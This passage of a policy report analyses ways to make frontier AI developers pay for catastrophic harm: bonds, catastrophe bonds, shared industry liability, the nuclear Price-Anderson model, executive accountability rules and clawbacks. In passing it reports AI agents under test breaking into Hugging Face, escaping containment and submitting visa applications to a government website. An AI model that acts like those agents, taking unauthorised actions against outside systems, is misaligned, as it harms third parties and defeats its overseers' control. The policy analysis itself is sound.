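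If investors expect to earn 10% a year and the bond earns 4%, a lab that ties up $7.5 billion gives up $450 million a year. The tests would produce a net benefit of only $60 million. One bond could back many releases, which would spread the cost across them, but a bond large enough to cover a catastrophe would still be a heavy burden for a company that needs cash to grow. A surety bond ties up less of the developer's money, if a guarantor is willing to take the risk.

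A bond can be much smaller if the developer forfeits it for skipping a precaution, whether or not any harm follows. The lab in the example would need another $60 million at stake to have a financial reason to test, so a bond slightly larger than that would be enough if the lab was certain to lose it for not testing. This is in effect a fine that the lab pays in advance, about 20 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. The regulator would have to know which tests were worth requiring and check that the lab had done them properly.

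It is also unclear when a developer should get its money back. A mining company can recover its bond once it has restored the land. A lab can shut down a closed model, but harm it caused may come to light years later. If the lab has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw them. Under the ARCH Act, developers would be liable for five years after they publish weights, so a legislature could require the bond for the same period. At 6% a year, that would cost the developer 30% of the bond's value.

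It is unclear from economic theory whether bonds or insurance would work better. Trout reports that requiring a company to hold assets may be better when the company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may be better when the company mainly controls how large the accident is. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because they care about more than their companies' present assets.

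### Catastrophe bonds

Property insurers already sell some of their hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by Weil and Reti, proposes doing the same for AI. A catastrophe bond differs from a bond that a developer forfeits, because investors put up the money and lose it if disaster strikes.

The developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. Investors would buy the bond, and the entity would hold their money in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer would pay the investors interest, called a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the entity would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the losses. Otherwise the investors would get their money back when the bond matured. Victims would not depend on an insurer's ability to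 pay, because the money would already be set aside.

The bond's terms have to define what counts as a catastrophe. The bond could pay out after a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay out after a measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, which is faster but might not match the harm people suffer. Or it could pay out once AI-related losses across the industry passed a threshold. That would avoid arguments about which lab was responsible, but careful labs would share the cost of a careless lab's failure. Weil and Reti suggest combining these triggers, for example by moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

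To reward safety, the coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each lab's safety practices. Labs would have to publish risk data and accept outside audits. Nobody has built such an index yet, though the proposal names several organisations whose evaluations could contribute to it.

The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. They would want several times that for taking on such an uncertain risk, so the estimated coupon is 10% to 14% of the collateral. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Weil and Reti think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

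At the starting size, the bonds would cover at most 2.5% of a $20 billion harm. They would also give labs only a weak financial incentive to improve safety. A lab that pays a $10 million coupon can't save more than $10 million a year through a better safety score, while the tests in the running example cost $100 million. A poor public score might still hurt a lab with customers or investors, but publishing scores doesn't require a bond.

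Investors may also dislike the timing of the losses. Hurricanes rarely move the stock market, but an AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their money. According to the proposal, investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, and if nobody would buy the bond at a plausible price, that would be useful information, since it would suggest that the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

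### Making labs pay for one another

When an insurer fails in the United States, other insurers in the state help pay its policyholders through a guaranty association. Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a similar system for AI in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). If a lab caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier labs would pay the rest. He notes that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that an AI system might help someone release a worse virus. Even the whole industry could not pay for that, but the labs together could pay far more than any one of them.

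Friedman mainly hopes that labs would watch each other. In the running example, the other labs would owe the $15 billion that the first lab could not pay. Their expected bill is $150 million if the first lab skips the tests and $30 million if it runs them, so testing saves them $120 million. Testing would cost the first lab only $60 million more than it expects to save, so its rivals would gain by paying that difference or by pressing the lab to test.

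They would have to act together, though. If four rivals had equal shares, each would save $30 million, so none would pay the $60 million alone. They would also need to see enough of each other's work to know who was taking risks. Labs guard that information closely, and a rival might exaggerate a danger to delay a competing product. Friedman suggests agreements on safety practices and outside audits, with an explicit exemption from antitrust law if necessary. He also expects labs to share safety tools more freely, because a rival's accident could cost them money.

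Each lab's share of the bill would depend on its risk, which Friedman would estimate from the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation similarly charges banks according to measures of risk. But a lab could run every available safety test without changing any of those three numbers, so unless the formula also measured precautions, it would mainly reward labs for being smaller.

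A lab might take more risks if it knew that others would cover its losses. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the others only after the responsible lab has run out of money. That lab would still lose as much as it does now, so it would have as much reason to take care. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a lab close to an important safety breakthrough or pass its staff and technology to a less careful owner. He therefore considers starting the shared payments earlier and treating them as loans that the responsible lab must repay.

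Like insurance, the plan depends on liability law. If courts rarely hold labs liable, their rivals will have little to fear.

### How the nuclear industry pays for accidents

The American nuclear industry has combined compulsory insurance with a shared pool for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it did so because people wanted to be sure there would be money for victims, and because private companies were reluctant to build reactors while a single accident could expose them to enormous claims.

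Nuclear plant owners must accept all liability for damage to the public, even if a supplier made the mistake. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what the industry has to pay. The amounts below come from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

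| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Industry pool | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the pool | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | About $750 million |
| Anything above the cap | Congress decides whether to provide money, and from where | Not fixed |

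The owners pay for the first layer every year, with an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. They pay into the second layer only after an accident that uses up the first, and the law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year. At that rate the industry would need more than six years to pay the full $15 billion, so some victims could wait years for their money.

No American nuclear accident has led to claims that exceeded the first layer of insurance. The largest claims came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The system compensated people quickly after a fairly cheap accident, but the pool that would have to pay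 for a more expensive one is untested.

#### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it lets nuclear companies avoid part of the cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service compares it with the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors and, according to media reports, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The cap for a similar accident at an American plant would be $47.8 billion, so either victims or taxpayers would bear the other $42 billion or more.

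Defenders reply that victims get a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers, and that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later or not at all. A company with few assets could not pay $90 billion even without a cap. These are good reasons to require companies to have funds available, but they do not show that the limit should be $47.8 billion. If a plant's owner could pay more than the cap requires, the cap protects the owner at the victims' expense.

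#### What the system has done for safety

American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for those that score badly. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety reports. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the real rate.

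Reactor owners also insure and inspect each other. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require insurance for cleaning up a plant after an accident, now at least $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, sells them this coverage. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice.

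*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and two top executives lost their jobs.

Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout (2026) gives insurers much of the credit in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. But the NRC also regulated and inspected the plants throughout this period, so we can't tell from the decline alone how much the insurers contributed. Premiums probably explain little of it, since a discount on a $1.5 million bill would hardly change how a company runs a nuclear plant. It seems more likely that incidents fell because inspectors could embarrass managers or report them to their boards.

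The pool gives a plant's owner little extra reason to be careful. After a $16 billion accident, the owner of the reactor that failed would pay about $166 million into the pool, which is around 1% of the damage and the same amount the owner of a perfectly safe reactor would pay. The risk of losing a valuable plant is a much stronger incentive, but a lab whose model causes a disaster might keep its data centres and most of its technology.

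### Applying the nuclear model to AI

Several authors want to adapt this system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes three layers of coverage for AI catastrophes, with insurers paying first, then the industry, then the government. In exchange for its promise to pay, the government could demand better security and more transparency. But for the industry layer to match the nuclear pool, five labs would have to promise about $3 billion each, compared with $158 million for each reactor.

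*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a smaller international scheme for nuclear accidents, the Paris Convention, whose private, national and international layers add up to at least €1.5 billion. It warns that insurers and claimants could disagree about what counts as an AI incident. Radiation leaves physical evidence, but people could argue for years about whether a model caused a cyberattack.

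In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes strict liability for AI catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not have to set money aside for the same disaster under several companies' policies. He would also cap the liability and require insurance. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap well above its assets would still make it pay more than it does now. He doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful.

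This defence of the cap works only if someone has committed in advance to cover damages up to the cap. Trout later estimated that commercial insurance for one company stops at about $20 billion. With a $200 billion cap, a pool or the government would have to cover much of the remaining $180 billion, or the developer would still be unable to pay it.

Trout had changed his mind by his 2025 article, in which he ranks the judgment-proof problem below the race between labs, the temptation to let competitors pay for safety research, and overconfidence. He now sees insurers mainly as outsiders who would consider disasters that ambitious founders prefer not to think about.

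His preferred mandate would apply to a few frontier developers and to specific catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, with no exclusions for critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they refused, force insurers to create a joint company like American Nuclear Insurers.

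If the lab in the running example bought $2 billion of cover at a fair price, running the tests would cut its premium by $16 million and its own expected losses by $40 million. That total of $56 million is not enough to persuade it to test. If the insurer charged 6% to 10% of the cover instead, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million. Cutting that by 80%, in line with the risk, would save the lab at least $96 million on top of the $40 million, and it would run the tests. But insurers charge such high prices because they are unsure how dangerous the models are, and they may not believe that a set of tests removes 80% of the danger.

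The insurer could refuse to cover a lab that had not tested. A joint company could do this because the labs could not buy cover elsewhere. A mutual might hesitate, since its members would be imposing a $100 million cost on one member to save the mutual $16 million in expected claims. To require the test anyway, they would have to care about the damage an accident could do to the whole industry's reputation. Trout thinks they would, and points to the nuclear plant owners, who all lost public support after Three Mile Island.

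Neither arrangement could cover the worst disasters. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure against those and charge developers a fee for each large training run. He criticises the government's old nuclear fees, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave its owner no reason to run it more safely. The AI fee would depend on the estimated risk, so a lab could lower its fee by testing.

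The government would estimate the risk by regularly surveying independent experts and developers. It would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the respondents had predicted, which is designed to make honesty the most profitable strategy. It could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help fund safety research. Developers would pay them before any disaster, including one that destroyed the government too and left nobody to pay compensation.

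Trout prefers this to Weil's punitive damages for near misses, which he thinks would send developers a confusing signal and might lead them to spend more on lawyers than on safety. He acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. Weil and Arnold reject a tax on AI risk because they do not think anyone can measure the risk before harm occurs. An insurer setting a premium for a frontier lab would face the same difficulty.

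## The case for personal accountability: executives answer with their pay, job or liberty

Damages, insurance premiums and forfeited bonds come out of a company's money, so its shareholders bear the cost. The person who approved the release may keep what she earned from it. Suppose the executive who heads the lab in the running example gets $5 million for releasing early and owns 1% of a company worth $5 billion. Skipping the tests raises the chance of a ruinous disaster from 0.2% to 1%. That costs her $400,000 in share value on average, so she still comes out $4.6 million ahead. A harsher liability rule would not change her choice, just as it would not change a judgment-proof company's.

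In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues that AI executives can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else while "risking nothing personally". Tsetis co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and now invests in Anthropic and xAI. He points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can already be personally liable, while one who releases a dangerous model usually isn't.

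Tsetis wants consequences for executives who release a system they know to be seriously risky, underfund their safety teams or ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the law should be civil or criminal. In his experience, personal liability made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist and ensured that problems reached him early. But if liability depends on what executives knew, it also gives them a reason to avoid asking about risks.

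### Whom the proposals would punish

In *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) wants executives such as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk to know they could spend years in prison. He would prefer sensible regulation, but he doesn't trust the Trump administration to provide it or to prosecute AI companies fairly. He therefore looks to state prosecutors and existing criminal law. One of his examples is an AI system that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes.

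Baker compares careless AI executives to drunk drivers, who go to jail because they greatly increase the chance of an accident. The comparison supports punishing people before anyone gets hurt, but there is no legal limit for releasing a model comparable to the blood alcohol limit that police can test drivers against.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create very broad criminal liability. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. A company that broke either rule would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders's office compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation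 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, applies the prison term to "persons", which could include an engineer as well as a chief executive. It also counts a system as superintelligent if someone could easily modify it to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor might argue that some existing models qualify. The penalties would apply even if the system did no harm, so they would enforce a ban rather than hold executives accountable for deployment errors.

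Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. Shortly before, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) described Hawley's plan as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users. The clauses reported after the announcement would make a case against developers easier to prove. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could both prosecute.

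Murphy said executives might go to jail if their products did damage. But the clauses 葉 lists apply to developers and operators, and a developer is normally a company. Unless the final text defines "developer" to include executives, a prosecutor would probably have to show that a particular executive took part in the offence.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products help someone commit a crime, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). Forkast adds that companies would be liable if they failed to fix known loopholes. The criminal penalties in Hawley's GUARD Act, which concerns children and chatbots, would also apply to companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously in April, according to the senator's office in *Senator Hawley’s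 GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

| Proposal | What triggers the penalty | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Serious harm that breaks existing criminal law | Companies and their chief executives |
| Tsetis | Knowingly taking serious risks, ignoring warnings or hiding problems | Executives, as well as their companies |
| Sanders and Casar | Breaking the ban or the pause | Companies (dissolution) and individuals (up to 20 years in prison) |
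| Hawley and Murphy | Hacking by an AI agent | Developers and operators |
| Uthmeier | Crimes committed with the help of an AI product | Companies |
| GUARD Act | Sexually explicit chats with minors, or urging them to self-harm or violence | Companies |

A criminal fine on a company has the same weakness as a civil one, since the shareholders pay it. A conviction can still damage executives' careers, and a court can order the company to change how it works. But a legislature that wants executives to bear the loss has to specify which of them are accountable, for what, and how much they stand to lose.

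### One named person for each risk

Britain has tried to answer those questions for its financial industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began at banks in March 2016 and expanded to insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run the regime. The PRA supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

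A regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their roles. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and larger firms must also keep a map of who is responsible for what, so that no important activity is left unassigned. Firms must certify at least once a year that less senior staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Conduct rules require almost everyone else to act with integrity and reasonable care. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know.

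If a firm breaks a rule, a regulator can penalise a senior manager when it proves that

- the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened, and
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

Parliament first put the burden of proof on the manager, but reversed this in 2016 before it took effect. Regulators consider what the manager knew or should have known at the time, whether she questioned the people she delegated to, and whether she acted on warnings. Penalties include fines and bans from the industry. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail, but nobody has gone to prison for it.

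#### The record

By April 2023, seven years after the regime began, regulators had publicly fined two senior managers for breaking its conduct rules. Regulators have penalised Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, twice, but neither case was about the risks his bank took. In 2018 they fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later fined him again and banned him from senior financial roles over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set the fine at £1.1 million.

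The other case looks much more like a deployment error. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. The PRA found that Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer, had not done enough to check that the bank's main technology supplier was ready, and fined him £81,620. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines, about 600 times as much, and £32.7 million in compensation to customers.

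A lab's head of testing who accepted a supplier's assurance that a test environment was sealed could face the same question as Abarca. But Abarca learned his penalty five years after the failure, and the amount would hardly deter a highly paid AI executive. If the regime makes managers more careful, it is probably mainly because they fear an investigation or the end of their careers, or because a written list of duties makes a problem harder to ignore.

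In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Those firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey couldn't show whether they took fewer risks. But the FCA's 2019 review of banks found that many firms could not explain what breaking the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

Firms also complain about the paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification rules from statute, so that regulators could write lighter ones, and requiring advance approval for fewer managers. The government wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden. Its proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps, which matters most for deployment errors.

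#### AI in British finance

The regime already covers financial firms' use of AI. The regulators decided against a separate senior manager for AI, so responsibility usually falls on whoever runs technology or risk. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms said someone was accountable for their approach to AI, but 46% had only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Many of these firms buy models from outside developers, which makes it harder for a manager to know what steps are reasonable. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI.

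A frontier lab would have an advantage here, since its managers can examine the model directly. A similar law for labs might require one person to answer for containing models during tests, another for security and a third for release decisions. Under such a law, the person responsible for containment at OpenAI would have had to show that resuming the hacking tests on July 7 was reasonable, given what staff had learned that week.

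### Signed certification

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If she does so wilfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

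The law could similarly require an executive to certify, before her lab releases a model, that the lab has run certain tests, that its report of the results is complete and that she has disclosed every serious failure she knows about. A prosecutor would then need to prove only that she knew the statement was false, not that she had foreseen the harm. She would also have a reason to question her staff before signing, and could ask each team leader to certify their own team's work.

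Nobody could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, because current tests cannot establish that. An executive could certify the test results instead, but one who signed an accurate account of poor tests would have done nothing wrong. Certification therefore works best when a regulator or outside auditor has already decided which tests matter.

### Criminal liability without proof of intent

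In 1971 and 1972, American food inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They had earlier found similar problems at its Philadelphia warehouse and had written to John Park, the company's president. Park said in court that he had assigned sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

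The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975), building on *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case about a drug company executive. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must prove that an executive's position gave her the authority to prevent or correct a violation and that she failed to do so. They don't have to prove that she took part in it or knew about it. She has a defence if she was powerless to prevent it.

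The penalty can be more severe than a $250 fine. In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a nationwide salmonella outbreak. Its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter, the chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, although prosecutors did not claim that they knew the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. The same food and drug law covers supplements, which may be why Tsetis felt personally responsible for his.

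The doctrine would not help prosecutors in the 2026 hacking cases. It applies to a few public health and safety laws that do not require proof of intent, and no such federal law covers frontier models. Congress could create an offence, such as releasing a model without a required test, and make the responsible officer liable for it.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, notes that the Supreme Court has largely limited criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. That limit would allow a short sentence for skipping a required test, but not 20 years in prison for an unforeseen disaster.

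### Taking back pay

Malus cancels pay that an executive has not yet received, and clawback recovers pay already received. Malus is easier to enforce because the company still has the money. Clawback may require suing an executive who has moved abroad or spent the money.

The main American rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10D-1, adopted in 2022. When a company listed on a US stock exchange corrects a material error in its accounts, it must work out how much incentive pay each executive would have received under the correct figures. It must then recover the difference for the previous three financial years, even if the executive was not at fault.

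The rule exempts private companies. It covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so it leaves out salaries and shares that an executive receives just for staying in the job. It also doesn't penalize safety failures. If a lab's model shut down a power grid and the lab's accounts were correct, its executives could keep all their bonuses.

British banking rules are a closer model for AI labs. Banks must be able to cancel or recover senior staff's bonuses for misconduct or a serious failure of risk management, and the clawback period lasts at least seven years. A lab's board could write a similar clause into its executives' contracts without waiting for a law. Triggers could include a serious safety incident or a finding that someone had ignored a warning.

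#### How large a clawback would have to be

Suppose an executive gains *B* from releasing early, skipping the tests raises the chance of a disaster by *d*, and she forfeits *C* if the disaster happens. If she cares only about her average gain, she will wait for the tests only if

*d* · *C* > *B*

In the running example, *B* is $5 million and *d* is 0.8 percentage points, or 0.008. The clawback must therefore exceed $5 million / 0.008 = $625 million. Taking back only the $5 million bonus would cost her $40,000 on average. A clawback can't recover more than the executive received, even from the few founders who might have $625 million to lose.

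The amount rises further if investigators might never trace the harm to the lab. As with a bond, it falls sharply if she pays when she skips the tests rather than when a disaster happens.

| What triggers the penalty | Added chance of paying if she skips the tests | Penalty needed to change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster, always traced to the lab | 0.8% | $625 million |
| A disaster, traced to the lab half the time | 0.4% | $1.25 billion |
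| Skipped tests, which an audit finds half the time | 50% | $10 million |
| Skipped tests, which an audit always finds | 100% | $5 million |

Real executives may be more cautious than this. Many people would give up $5 million to avoid even a small chance of losing everything they own, and some would give up more to avoid prison. But $625 million is so much larger than $10 million that penalties for skipped procedures still look much more practical. A lab could hold back $10 million of an executive's pay until an auditor confirms that the tests took place.

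Such a penalty is only as effective as the procedures it enforces. If the required tests miss the real danger, an executive can pass the audit and still release a harmful model. She may also stop looking for other problems, which is the checklist mentality that Tsetis wants personal liability to prevent. The British duty to take reasonable steps is a useful addition because it covers warnings that no list anticipated, but enforcing it requires more judgment from the regulator.

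### Companies can pay for their executives

Indemnification and directors' and officers' insurance would shift the cost from executives to shareholders and insurers. Lawmakers can forbid both. Rule 10D-1 bars companies from indemnifying executives for pay they have to return and from paying for insurance against that loss. The FCA bans firms from paying, or insuring against, the fines it imposes on their staff. An executive can't transfer a prison sentence or an industry ban to anyone else.

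The company could still raise her salary to make up for the risk. That would cost shareholders money, but it would not remove her incentive to run the tests if she received the raise either way, because she would still lose $10 million by skipping them. It is harder to object to the company paying her legal costs, because an innocent executive also needs a lawyer, and the fees can be ruinous.

### Many people make the decision

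Dozens of people may contribute to a release, and each may know only part of the danger. It would be unfair to punish OpenAI's on-call responders for letting the tests continue in June if their advice was reasonable given what they knew.

In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) favours judging the company as a whole. He notes that some American courts have combined the acts and knowledge of several employees to establish a company's fault, even when no single employee was guilty. He thinks harm from AI can usually be traced to a corporate failure in design, testing, deployment or supervision. In the long run, he expects the role of managers' personal fault to be marginal.

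That would make it easier to compensate victims, but the executive would keep her $5 million. Supporters of personal accountability would instead assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The senior manager for containment would answer only for whether she had set up a reasonable system for stopping dangerous tests, not for each engineer's mistake.

The law should name whoever has the power to stop a release, which in many labs will be the chief executive. If a lab named its head of safety but let the chief executive overrule her, she would take the blame for decisions she could not control.

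### Nobody intended the crime

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like a criminal indictment with "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent". But most serious crimes require a guilty mind, such as intent or knowledge, which a prosecutor cannot find in the model. No one at OpenAI told its agents to break into another company, either.

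*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit for computer crime, would not bring charges for these break-ins under the current hacking statute. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Experts interviewed for *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also thought that criminal cases would face an extremely high burden.

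Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI and cybersecurity, told Johnson that only the first company could claim to be surprised. After several break-ins, a lab knows what its models can do. This is a good argument that a lab was reckless if it repeated the test without better containment. The argument is weaker under a statute that requires knowledge of a particular intrusion, because a lab can know that a model might break into some company without knowing that it is breaking into Hugging Face.

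Legislators can change what prosecutors have to prove. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, would treat a company's AI system much like an employee, so that the system's conduct would count as the company's. Slabe objects that this would ignore how good the company's safeguards were and would still require courts to infer a guilty mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour.

Slabe proposes a new offence modelled on a British law that punishes large organisations for failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Internal use would count as deployment, so the offence could cover models that escape during tests. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions, which puts the burden of proof on that point on the side that has the evidence.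 A prosecutor could also act when the victim preferred not to sue. Slabe thinks Hugging Face, for example, had commercial reasons to cooperate with OpenAI rather than sue it.

His proposed offence would punish only companies. A legislature could extend it so that, when a company is convicted, the named senior manager also answers for her own failure to take reasonable steps. Slabe led the introduction of harsher laws as a policy adviser in Australia. Under these workplace manslaughter laws, an officer whose negligence causes a worker's death can face up to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove negligence, but not intent to kill.

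## The case for existing law and safe harbours

Strict liability, compulsory insurance and most of the personal penalties would need new legislation. The Trump administration thinks courts can already make developers pay. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI companies to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026).

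Others accept that courts could make developers pay but worry that the rulings would be unpredictable. They propose a safe harbour for developers that let an outsider verify their safety practices or that disclose their models' limits.

### The Trump administration's position

Bessent was urging Congress not to give labs an exemption from liability, which he thought they had asked for. Days earlier Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on labs to slow down and had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. He seems to have wanted protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Such a waiver would not stop victims from suing. But Bessent had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, as FedScoop notes.

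David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the labs a similar answer. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or for an approval process that would override product liability. He argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them.

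Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said labs "can slow down any time they want to". Labs can slow down, but a lab that expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm it causes has little financial reason to do so.

The administration took a firmer line on October 9, shortly after Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department had processed none of them. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded that all AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It called this "not optional", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

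Taken literally, the demand goes further than negligence law, because it applies even to a company that took reasonable care. But the statement cited no statute and named no penalty, so if a lab refused to compensate someone, the government would still need to find a law that the lab had broken.

### Would existing law make developers pay?

In the United States, most claims for damages arise under state law, and victims have to bring them. The federal government can prosecute, and President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. But the main hacking statute would require both prosecutors and victims to prove intent.

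Sacks's reliance on product liability has a different weakness. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service, which product liability doesn't cover. That may be changing, and the AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products. But even makers of self-driving technology, which is part of a physical car, escaped liability in most early cases. Haykel notes that no US jury found Tesla liable for a crash involving Autopilot until August 2025.

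Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

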